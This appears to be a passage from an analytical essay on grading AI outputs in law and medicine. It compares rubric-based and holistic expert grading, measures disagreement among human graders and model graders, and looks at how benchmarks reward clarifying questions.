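| Who gave the human grades | The instructor who set the exam | Research assistants with a sample solution |
| Who wrote the rubric | The same instructor | A legal expert, from the instructor's guidance |
| Model's agreement without rubric or sample solution | .58 | .31 |
| Best agreement with both | .91 | .60 |

The .91 in public law matches the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who also had his rubric. But it is the best result from many models on only 16 scripts, so some of it may be luck. More guidance didn't help every model. According to Nagl, the rubric improved GPT-5's agreement more than the sample solution did, and using both improved it most, but the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

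The lower figure in criminal law could have several causes. The scripts were more than four times as long, and students had months to research a more complex case. Al Zubaer and colleagues also acknowledge that the criminal-law rubric may not fully reflect how the instructor meant to weigh the issues. The result is consistent with the idea that a rubric works best when the person who wrote it also does the grading.

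### What could reconcile these results

Comparison added nothing on the American exams, but this conflicts with JudgmentBench less than it seems to. GPT-5 had the professor's rubric both when it graded scripts one at a time and when it compared them, while the lawyers in JudgmentBench compared answers without a rubric. Comparison may therefore help mainly when the grader has no good list of what to look for.

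The standard used in the exam studies also favors the rubric. In the German public-law study, the instructor wrote the rubric and used it to assign the grades that the model had to match. If his rubric overlooked a quality of good legal writing, his grades probably did too, and a model could match them perfectly without assessing that quality. In JudgmentBench, the intended order of quality came from outside the rubric, so a gap in the criteria could make rubric scores agree less with that order.

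The answers themselves probably matter most. In the public-law case, a city council banned feeding pigeons without putting the ban on its meeting agenda, and a resident challenged an order to stop. Some students will miss the agenda problem, and a criterion about it easily separates them from those who see it. Grades on this exam ranged from 1 to 15 out of 18. A capable model that writes three answers to the same question is more likely to mention the main issues every time and vary in how well it analyses them. A rubric that mostly checks whether an answer mentions each issue would then work well for the students' answers and badly for the model's.

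This would also explain the many ties in JudgmentBench, but no study has tested it directly. Length may also have raised the agreement on exams, since law grades tend to rise with length and model graders favour long answers. Developers who compare strong models should still take the possibility seriously, because two such models' answers probably resemble each other more than the best and worst exam answers in a law class do.

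Yang and colleagues have released their answers and judgments, so other researchers can try different rubrics on them. Researchers could also add criteria based on lawyers' reasons for their choices, then test the new rubrics on fresh answers of equal length. If the new rubrics recovered the intended order as well as comparisons did, Harvey's rubrics were probably the problem. If comparisons still did better, researchers could check whether the advantage grew with experience. If it was just as large for junior lawyers, that would suggest that comparing is easier than using a rubric. If it was largest for senior lawyers, that would be better evidence that they have expertise they cannot put into a list.

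## Whether experts agree enough to serve as the standard

All these tests treat the lawyers' preferences as the standard. But if two lawyers would choose differently, or one lawyer would choose differently next week, a rubric that doesn't match a choice may not be wrong. Holistic grading can be used to correct a rubric only if the experts' judgment is reasonably consistent.

### Three kinds of noise

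In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several ways that professionals' judgments of the same case vary. Suppose Anna and Ben grade the same two scripts on the German scale of 0 to 18 points.

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Anna is three points more generous on average, which is *level noise*. But she gives script 1 five more points than Ben does and script 2 only one more, so leniency alone doesn't explain the differences. Perhaps she consistently values the bold argument in script 1 more than he does, which would be *pattern noise*. Or perhaps she read it straight after four poor scripts and would give it 10 tomorrow, which would be *occasion noise*. To find out which it is, Anna would have to grade the script again after forgetting her first grade.

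An exam board can correct level noise by taking three points off all of Anna's grades. Pairwise comparison avoids level noise because a generous grader is generous to both answers. Neither method removes pattern noise, because Anna would still like script 1 more than Ben does.

### How far law examiners differ

In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), Hufeld (2024) had 23 people grade 15 student scripts from a beginners' mock exam in administrative law in Munich. Each person graded ten scripts with a model solution but no marking instructions. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, and one script received grades from 4 to 14. Four scripts averaged below the pass mark of 4, yet 44% of their individual grades were passes.

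The 6.47-point gap is between the two most extreme of 15 or 16 graders, but a student normally has only one or two. Judging by the average standard deviation of 1.85, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points, which is still a large difference near the pass mark.

Some of the disagreement between graders was level noise, meaning that some graders were harsher overall than others. Two people who graded the same ten scripts gave average grades of 4.7 and 8.4. But overall harshness doesn't explain why another grader gave one script the lowest grade it received from anyone and a different script its joint highest. By a rough calculation from the published grades, level noise accounts for about a third of the variation between graders. The rest is pattern noise, which is graders differing in how they judge particular scripts, and occasion noise, which is the same grader judging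 differently at different times.

For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), Klein and Hart collected 80 answers to the same contracts question from 16 law schools and had American professors (17, according to Nagl) grade them all on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was .58 for a single professor's grades, and the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of .96. Klein and Hart called this high agreement, whereas Nagl cites the same study as evidence that graders disagree. In a recent German study that Nagl co-authored, three reviewers who graded case solutions blind reached agreement of .63.

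An intraclass correlation depends on the scripts as well as the graders. In simplified form, it is

**variance between scripts ÷ (variance between scripts + variance between graders of the same script)**

Hufeld calculated it separately for three groups of five scripts. For two of the groups, his published grades give these figures:

| | Variance between scripts | Variance between graders | Intraclass correlation |
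|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts 1 to 5 | 5.3 | 3.3 | .62 |
| Scripts 6 to 10 | 21.3 | 3.4 | .86 |

The graders disagreed about equally in both groups. The second group's correlation is higher because that group included an outstanding script and two that failed. If the scripts had been much closer in quality, with a variance of 1, the same disagreement would have given a correlation of only about .23. This may help explain why the lawyers in JudgmentBench, who scored answers from a single capable model, reached only .44 with rubrics.

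A point scheme seems to reduce the disagreement. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) had 14 assistants grade the 16 public-law scripts that Al Zubaer and colleagues later gave to models. Eight received a scheme that assigned points to each section of the solution, and six received only the solution. Nagl reports that the spread of grades was 2.94 points with the scheme and 5.25 without.

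This is good evidence that examiners can agree more closely, although it comes from one exam. But a scheme that gave every script seven points would also reduce the spread to zero. Strecker and colleagues stress that consistent grading means different graders give the same script similar grades, not that different scripts get similar grades. Graders who follow the same scheme can also all repeat a mistake its author made.

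### Physicians who were already using criteria

For HealthBench, OpenAI had several physicians judge whether the same reply met the same criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and OpenAI's model grader agreed with them about as often. Saying that a model grades as well as physicians is therefore a modest claim.

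In that analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Their actual agreement was therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

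The physicians still disagreed even though they were applying written criteria. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, physicians chose between whole answers and agreed about 70% of the time, which is 40% of the way from chance agreement (50%) to perfect agreement. The two projects used different questions and answers, so this comparison doesn't show that either method produces more agreement, but it gives no sign that criteria have a large advantage.

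Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the verdicts by source.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it concerned | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

They treat the last row as pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the disagreement. The row also includes differences between replies that physicians agree about, such as when one reply plainly tells the user to call an ambulance and another plainly doesn't. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of graders differ, or about .11 here, out of a total variance of .18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variation, and agreed differences between replies graded on the same criterion account for a little over 20%.

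Even so, the physicians differed little in general strictness. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A yes-or-no criterion may allow smaller differences in strictness than an 18-point scale, where each grader has to decide what a 9 means.

The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. But the data covered just 34 criteria, which OpenAI reuses across many conversations, and most of those call for a value judgment, so the data are weak evidence about HealthBench's thousands of case-specific criteria. Experts may agree more when criteria are more specific. Nagl reports that attorneys who marked yes-or-no criteria written for particular legal research questions reached a kappa of .64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

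The clearest clue to why physicians disagree came from a subset of 8,526 cases in which a separate group process had already classified each conversation's uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

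Suppose a mother asks how much paracetamol to give her child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician may imagine a typical ten-year-old and accept a reply that gives a dose, while another thinks of a toddler and rejects it. Adding the child's weight to the question might remove the disagreement, but the question would then no longer test whether a model asks for the weight.

The result for medical ambiguity doesn't show that doctors agree on hard medical questions. If a criterion requires a reply to state that the evidence is divided, two doctors can agree that the reply does so even if they would choose different treatments. The categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of its causes remain unknown.

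### Error or legitimate difference

Disagreement is clearly error if the same expert would judge the same case differently on another day without a new reason, which is called occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement among those physicians is occasion noise.

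German examination law makes a similar distinction. Nagl explains that each examiner may set her own standard for an exam but must apply it equally to every script. In effect, the law allows level and pattern differences between examiners, but does not allow an examiner's standard to change from one day to the next. Strecker and colleagues likewise regard some latitude as part of the subject and want to remove only the avoidable variation.

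In the case of the engineer's bonus, one senior lawyer might ask the buyer for consent at once, while another might first check the disclosure schedule to avoid raising a problem that doesn't exist. If the rubric gives points for asking the buyer today, graders will agree more often, but only because whoever wrote the rubric has chosen one side. Some of the agreement a rubric produces may come from settling such disputes in advance, and readers can't tell from a score which disputes were settled that way.

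When two experts disagree, developers could learn more by showing them each other's reasons and asking them to judge again. If one says she had missed a sentence, the disagreement came from an error. If each understands the other's reasons and neither changes their mind, developers have grounds to record both verdicts instead of calling one wrong.

### What a panel adds

Averaging several experts reduces the influence of any one of them. If a single grader has reliability *r* and the graders' errors are independent, the average of *k* graders has reliability

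**k*r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

Starting from the .58 in Klein and Hart's study, the formula gives:

| Graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | .58 |
| 2 | .73 |
| 3 | .81 |
| 5 | .87 |
| 17 | .96 |

Adding a second grader helps more than adding the last twelve combined. In Bavaria's state law exams, two examiners grade each script, and a third joins them if the two grades differ by three points or more. According to Nagl, federal constitutional law doesn't forbid the second examiner from seeing the first one's grade. Sharing the grade saves effort, but it weakens the independence that the formula depends on.

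The choice between one expert and a panel also affects how good a model looks. A model that perfectly reproduced the professors' underlying consensus would correlate about .76 (the square root of .58) with a single professor and .98 with the average of all 17. A benchmark's correlation with human experts therefore means little unless its developers say how many experts graded each answer.

Panels take a lot of expert time when the work is long to read. Each GDPval comparison took more than an hour, so five experts would need over five hours combined to judge a single pair. In the HealthBench disagreement data, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, which is enough to reveal a disagreement but not to settle it by majority.

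Combining experts' ratings can hide a serious warning. If three doctors accept a reply and two think it is dangerous, a majority vote records the reply as acceptable. The two may be mistaken, or they may have noticed a drug interaction that the others missed. Developers should examine such splits before combining the ratings, particularly when the dissenters give the same reason.

### Biases that experts share

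Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. In Klein and Hart's study, the professors' average grade correlated .56 with answer length and .25 with handwriting quality. Two laymen also graded the answers, and their average correlated .63 with the professors' average. Since the professors' average was already very reliable, adding more professors would hardly have changed these figures.

Grades probably correlate with length partly because better answers tend to be longer. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that high grades went to students who wrote about the major issues and argued both sides, which takes space. The laymen may have recognized clear reasoning without knowing the law. Grades on the contracts question also correlated .71 with the students' course grades, which suggests that the question grades measured something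 lasting, though some students may write long, legible answers in every exam.

The effect of the writer's identity on grades is harder to interpret. Glöckner and Towfigh (2016), in *Messgenauigkeit und Fairness in Staatsprüfungen*, report differences between groups in German state exam grades. Nagl cites related work that found differences by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name. These differences don't prove that graders are biased, because candidates may also differ in preparation. Hufeld notes that the number of practice exams also affected grades. A direct test of bias would give graders the same script under different names.

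Another possible bias is the *halo effect*, in which one strong impression affects a grader's other scores. An elegant opening may make a grader more forgiving of a weak argument later. In Dankbaar and colleagues' study of emergency doctors, the scores for nine broad skills correlated .85 with the overall mark. A halo effect would produce that result, but so would doctors who are good at most things. Separate criteria don't prevent the problem if one person marks them all, since an impression from one can carry over to the next. Giving each criterion to a different grader would stop that, but then nobody would judge the answer as a whole.

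## Priority, order and disqualifying errors

If each criterion goes to a different grader, nobody is likely to notice that the most important sentence comes last. A single grader working through the whole list might notice but has nowhere to record it, so the total score is the same wherever that sentence appears, as with the reply about the aching jaw.

### Four replies to one emergency

Suppose a woman writes that her father's right arm has suddenly gone weak and he is slurring his words. These are signs of a stroke, and she should call an ambulance at once. A rubric gives 10 points for telling her to call and 2 points for each of ten minor remarks, such as that a trapped nerve can also weaken an arm. A reply with all eleven items earns 30 points whether the advice to call an ambulance comes first or last.

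The obvious fix is to add another criterion, "tells her to call an ambulance in the first two sentences". How well this works depends on how many points the criterion is worth.

| Reply | No criterion for order | Criterion worth 10 points | Criterion worth 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance first, then ten minor remarks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten minor remarks, then ambulance | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
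| Ambulance only | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Ten minor remarks only | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

At 10 points, the new criterion separates the first two replies. But a bare "call an ambulance now" only ties with the reply that never mentions an ambulance, and it loses to the one that buries the instruction. Many doctors would rather the woman got the bare instruction than the buried one. For the scores to match that preference, the criterion for order must be worth more than the 20 points that all ten minor remarks earn together.

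Dawes found that exact weights seldom matter much, but here they decide the ranking, and later additions can easily reverse it. If someone adds criteria for five more minor remarks, at 2 points each, the response that buries the instruction again outscores the one that gives only the instruction, even though the criterion for order is unchanged. Deducting points for length would discourage the extra remarks, but it would not move the ambulance instruction to the top.

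The haemophilia rubric has a criterion of this kind. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) gives a legal example, a 73-criterion rubric for a memo on a prospective supplier. One criterion requires the executive summary to state the contract's total value of $43.2 million, so a memo that gives the figure only on page nine would fail it.

### When the right order depends on the facts

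The writer of a task-specific rubric can prescribe an order because she knows the case, but a small change in the facts can make that order wrong, as an exam question from Poland shows. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) describes the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The Chamber first checks formal points, such as whether the appeal arrived in time, and may never reach the merits of a late appeal.

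In the 2025 exam case, the ten-day deadline ended on a Saturday, so the law extended it to the following Monday and the appeal was in time. A good judgment needs only a sentence or two on this before it turns to the real dispute. If the tenth day had been the Friday, an appeal filed on the Monday would have been late, and the deadline would have been almost the whole answer. The criterion "deals with the deadline first" suits both versions, but it gives one sentence on the deadline the same credit as three pages.

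An examiner can solve this by adapting the rubric, because the dates are in the file. Adapting it is harder when the facts come out during a conversation. A mother writes that her small son has a fever. If he has a rash that doesn't fade under the pressure of a glass, the reply should first tell her to get emergency help. If he has no rash and is drinking and playing, the reply can start with advice on fluids and what to watch for. A rubric for the opening reply can require the rash warning near the top, but a rubric for the second reply needs a different order for each answer the mother might give. Three unknown yes-or-no facts already make eight combinations.

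A general criterion, such as "puts the most urgent point first", covers all eight, but as with the general item on dangerous drug combinations, the grader still has to do the expert work. That may be acceptable in emergencies, since most doctors would agree about a stroke. It is less promising for a legal memo with three serious problems, because deciding which one should worry the client most is a large part of the job.

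### People who had the right answer in front of them

Order matters only if readers miss some of what an answer contains. The best evidence that they do comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues from the University of Oxford and partners, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right step for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

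Bean and colleagues assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+. The remaining 301 used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
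|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share falls from 95% to 69% and then to less than 35%. The first drop has little to do with order. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also misread some messages. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

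In the second drop, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the user left it out of the final answer. This happened in at least 34 of every 100 conversations, and the chatbot would have met a criterion such as "names a relevant condition" in all of them. The control group, with no assigned chatbot, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

Part of the reason is that the chatbots also suggested wrong conditions. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of them were correct. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions, which would have been right about 34% of the time. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* likewise reports that replies often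 mixed good and poor recommendations. A rubric that only gives points for correct conditions would not account for the wrong ones. Deducting points for wrong conditions would, but it could also penalize a reply for mentioning a less likely diagnosis, which doctors often have good reason to do.

None of this proves that the order of the suggestions was to blame, because Bean and colleagues did not vary it. A general practitioner who worked on the study writes, in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. They may also have noticed it and not believed it, or the chatbot may have called it unlikely. Researchers could isolate the effect of order by giving everyone the same replies, with the decisive point first for half of the readers and last for the other half, and asking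 what they would do next.

The results on urgency also limit what better ordering could achieve, because moving a wrong recommendation to the top of a reply would make things worse. Given the full scenario, the models recommended the right level of care in only 56% of cases on average. Participants chose it in about 43%, with no significant difference between those who had a chatbot and those who did not.

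In the test on order, a second model playing the patient is a poor substitute for a worried person who skims, because the model takes in the whole of a long reply. Bean and colleagues tried simulated patients in the same ten scenarios as real participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their results showed no relation to which scenarios real people found hard.

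The participants were also only pretending to be ill, and real fear might make people read more or less carefully. Data collection ran from August to October 2024, so the models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better.

### High marks for judgments that failed

The Oxford participants were laypeople. An expert grader should see immediately which point matters most, and the Polish exam tested whether a model grader can. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and must avoid any "cardinal" error, which disqualifies the judgment even if the rest is correct.

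Karp and colleagues submitted judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) to the official committee, which marked them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same judgments, criteria drawn from the committee's documents, and a twelve-point key to the correct solution. Each cell of the table gives the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude and Bielik, in that order.

| Criterion and maximum | Committee | GPT-4o as grader |
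|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Wording and logic of the ruling (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37, 30, 8** | **88, 90, 85** |

Nagl cites this result as evidence that a rubric does not catch every fundamental error. But the committee used the same criteria, and its points alone put all three judgments well below 50, so they failed even without the rule on cardinal errors. The first explanation to consider is therefore that the grader misapplied the criteria. More than three quarters of the difference in points comes from two criteria, legal provisions and analysis of the facts, and both require the grader to know whether the legal argument is good.

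In one case, a public buyer had rejected a bid because a document was incomplete. According to the key, the buyer should have asked the bidder for the missing pages under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3), which restricts such additions, and the committee found that it had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o also flagged the use of the wrong paragraph, but it labeled this "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two points out of 30, even though the error decided the case.

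GPT-4o seems to have overlooked other errors altogether. The committee found that all three judgments named the wrong panel of adjudicators, and the key included the reason a single member could hear the case. GPT-4o's comments on the construction of the judgments were about headings and organization.

The rubric is still partly at fault. It allots 30 points to "correct selection and interpretation" of the law but doesn't specify how many to deduct for a wrong paragraph. GPT-4o had to guess the deduction without the experience that committee members relied on. A narrower criterion, such as "orders the buyer to request the missing pages under Article 107(2)", worth 15 points, would have left less room for error.

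The rule on cardinal errors matters more for a better candidate. The committee gave GPT-4.1's judgment 18 of 20 points for construction even though it named the wrong panel, which Karp and colleagues list as a cardinal error. A candidate who made only that mistake could score above 90 and still have written a judgment that should not stand. GPT-4o's instructions contained neither the pass mark nor the rule. Adding the rule would have helped only with errors that GPT-4o detected and classified as serious, and its comments give little reason to expect that it would have done so.

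Holistic grading might not have been safer. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked professional at first glance, even to the committee. The faults appeared on closer reading. A hurried expert who gave a single overall mark might have been as generous as GPT-4o.

The study is small. It used three judgments on one case, and the only model that graded them is now dated. The committee also knew that models had written the texts, which may have made it harsher, although its members said the work was so far below that of human candidates that this made no difference. GPT-4o did not grade any human candidates' judgments, so it is unknown whether it would have given those 85 points too. A better test would include human candidates' judgments, some that had passed and some that had failed, and would change one thing at a time, starting with a stronger grader, then narrower criteria,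 then an explicit list of disqualifying errors. If the stronger grader came close to the committee's marks using the original criteria, the rubric would not be the main problem.

### Choosing which criteria matter

Narrower criteria and lists of fatal errors require someone to decide beforehand what matters most in each case. Expert time is expensive, so developers would like a model to make that decision. Karkehabadi and colleagues studied this for due diligence, the checks that lawyers make before a client buys a company or signs a large contract. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol each task's instructions and documents and had it look for possible criteria in five ways, including reading the contract clause by clause and tracing each name across documents.

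On four test tasks, the model proposed 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which covered 87.6% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior practitioners. Those rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria each. The model's lists were too long for a practical rubric, so the researchers shortened them in two ways. One method selected criteria without access to the experts' rubric. The other used that rubric, adding at each step the candidate that covered the most remaining expert criteria.

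| Candidates kept | Expert criteria covered, chosen without the experts' rubric | Expert criteria covered, chosen with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 places, the first method kept well under half of what the pool offered. It scored each candidate by its average similarity to the five candidates most like it and did not ask a model which ones mattered, so the result does not show that models cannot tell what is important. This scoring favours points that recur in the pool. If a dozen candidates concern the price in slightly different words, all of them can rank high, while the only candidate about a clause that lets the other side withdraw ranks low. The second method had access to the answers, so a method that had to choose without them could not be expected to match it.

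Karkehabadi and colleagues tried two methods in which a language model selected the criteria, either by judging each candidate individually or by picking a representative from each group of similar ones. Both methods discarded useful criteria and lowered the F1 score by .098 compared with keeping the whole pool. F1 combines the share of expert criteria that a list covers with the share of the list's items that match an expert criterion. Dropping the least repeated 30% of candidates raised it by .066. This is direct evidence of poor selection by a model, but it comes from only two methods. The same model also matched candidates to the experts' criteria, and no human checked the matches.

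The measure has the same weakness as the rubrics it evaluates, because it counts every expert criterion equally. A list that covers 35% of them might include the five about problems that would stop the deal, or it might consist mostly of formatting items. The researchers suggest, among other remedies, a little feedback from a reviewer. A lawyer could mark the few points in the pool that belong at the top of the memo or whose absence should fail it. Nobody has measured whether that would take less time than writing the rubric from scratch.

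## Asking the right clarifying question

Sometimes a reply should open with a question. Someone should ask the woman with the aching jaw whether she is in pain right now, and the junior lawyer should have asked whether the engineer's bonus was on the disclosure schedule. The right question is the one whose answer would improve the advice most on average, considering both how likely the advice is to change and how much better it would become. Decision theorists call this average improvement the *value of information*.

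### What a question is worth

A doctor is choosing between two drugs for a woman who has a 20% chance of being pregnant. Drug A works better but can badly harm a fetus, so it is worth 10 if she isn't pregnant and −50 if she is. Drug B is worth 6 either way.

| What the doctor does | Not pregnant (80%) | Pregnant (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes A without asking | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Prescribes B without asking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
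| Asks, then chooses | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |

The last average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Without asking, the doctor can do no better than 6, so the question is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2. Suppose the doctor instead asks how long the woman has had her symptoms, but would prescribe B whatever she answered. That question is worth 0, yet both questions meet the criterion "asks a follow-up question".

A question can be valuable even if the answer rarely changes the decision. If the chance of pregnancy is 5%, drug A is the better choice for a doctor who doesn't ask, with an average value of 7, and 19 in 20 women would still get it if the doctor did ask. Asking still adds 2.8 to the average, because it spares the twentieth woman a serious harm. If the chance is 0.1%, asking adds less than 0.1, and a busy doctor could reasonably skip the question.

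### Why questions are hard to grade with criteria

A rubric for this case could include the criterion "asks whether she might be pregnant". A reply with ten questions would meet it if one was about pregnancy. But patients have to read and answer all ten, and some will give up. If the time and patience each question takes count as 0.4, ten questions add up to 4, which is more than the useful one is worth. The rubric could limit the number of questions, though a complicated case may need several.

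Grading a single reply also can't show whether the model uses the patient's answer. A model may ask about pregnancy, be told "yes" and recommend drug A anyway. HealthBench's criteria for seeking missing context have the same limit, because they apply only to the model's next reply.

Sometimes the adviser should answer at once. For the father's stroke, no reply to a question would change the advice to call an ambulance, and asking wastes time. In less urgent cases, the adviser can sometimes give conditional advice instead of asking a question, such as "take B if there is any chance that you are pregnant, and A if not". If the woman knows the answer and reads carefully, this advice is worth the same 9.2 as asking, but it fails a criterion that requires a question.

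An expert who grades the same reply as a whole can handle some of this better. She can mark down a tiresome list of questions, accept conditional advice, and give credit for a good question that the rubric writer didn't think of. But she doesn't see the patient's answer either, so she has to guess what it would have been and what the model would have done with it. Experts may guess differently, and the HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when context was missing. No study seems to have directly compared rubric and holistic grading on this point.

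### Points for decisive questions

Some benchmarks include few queries that need clarification. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, started from more than 50,000 real queries. Its developers scored the queries on completeness and other criteria, and rewrote unclear ones before choosing 622 for experts to annotate. This makes the answers easier to grade, but probably removes many of the cases in which a lawyer would most need to ask a question.

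The developers of *PLawBench* did the opposite in its 60 client consultations. Legal experts adapted real Chinese judgments into clients' stories and deliberately left out or obscured important facts. Each criterion names one missing fact that the model should ask about, and its points depend on how much that fact matters legally:

| Legal weight of the missing fact | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
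| Decides the nature of the case | 3 | Did Li Fang personally sign the IOU for the loan of 50,000 yuan? |
| Affects liability, compensation or the burden of proof | 2 | How many children do the parents have? |
| Affects a detail of the client's rights | 1 | What role has Liu's wife played in the company? |

These points only roughly measure the value of information, because they reflect how much a fact matters but not how likely the answer is to be a surprise. Models also lose three points for each vague question, such as whether the client is hiding anything, up to a maximum of six. But the scheme doesn't deduct points for asking many specific questions, so a long list can still score well.

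GPT-5.2 did best on these consultations with 79.6% of the points, and GPT-4o got 47.9%. Ernie 5.0 got only 27.8%, although it earned 62.9% on tasks that involve analysing a case from given facts. At least for that model, being able to analyse given facts was not enough to ask for the right ones.

Questions can be hard for a model grader to judge too. PLawBench compared possible graders with legal experts and found that GPT-5.1's marks correlated .81 with the experts' for case analysis but only .47 for consultations. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was chosen as the grader, reached .86 on consultations.

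### Models that had to request the facts

People who use chatbots often leave out important facts, as the Oxford study found, and chatbots don't always ask for them. Dubois, a physician, describes in *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found* how he told ChatGPT about two made-up symptoms, hand pain and a severe headache, and both times it gave advice without asking him anything. When he told it to ask all the questions it needed before responding, it began to gather the kind of information a doctor would want. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model may be able to ask useful questions and still not do so by default.

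Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer, written by a haematologist and reviewed by other specialists. Each case had three rounds. At every turn, the model could request one piece of information, such as a blood count or a biopsy result, or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The benchmark stopped a case after too many wrong requests.

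Five copies of GPT-5 Mini compared each solution with the specialists' reference and voted on whether each part was correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The overall score is the average for the diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses and the treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average across models was 56.3%. The models requested less information as the cases went on.

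| | Round 1: first visit | Round 2: hospital tests | Round 3: long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

It is a mistake to stop asking questions in the last round, because the genetic results that often determine treatment only become available then. In one case, 29 models got the first diagnosis right, but by the third round 26 of them no longer had a fully correct diagnosis. They typically recognized that the disease was now acute myeloid leukaemia but did not give the exact subtype and risk group.

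Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher overall (a correlation of .69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in seeking information, not in medical knowledge. Their evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Better models may both ask for more and know more, and the third round also required a more precise diagnosis than the first. The measure counts how many items a model requested, not how useful they were, so a model that ordered every test would get 100%, while a haematologist who needed only three well-chosen tests would score lower. Giving the same models the complete file would test the conclusion directly. If their scores rose sharply, the failure to ask was probably the main problem.

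The study also shows how a model that has not asked enough can score well on a rubric and still miss the diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues graded the written reasoning of 17 models with an adapted version of R-IDEA, a rubric for clinical reasoning. It gives up to four points for summarizing the case, and up to two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the discussion of alternatives. The average score was 8.22 out of 10, and 91% of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning scored at least 6, a proposed threshold for high quality.

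Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of .56), so the rubric did measure something useful, even though the paper's abstract describes the two as having "decorrelated". The grader was Claude Opus 4.6, which may favour reasoning by other Claude models, and the researchers checked only 50 of its verdicts.

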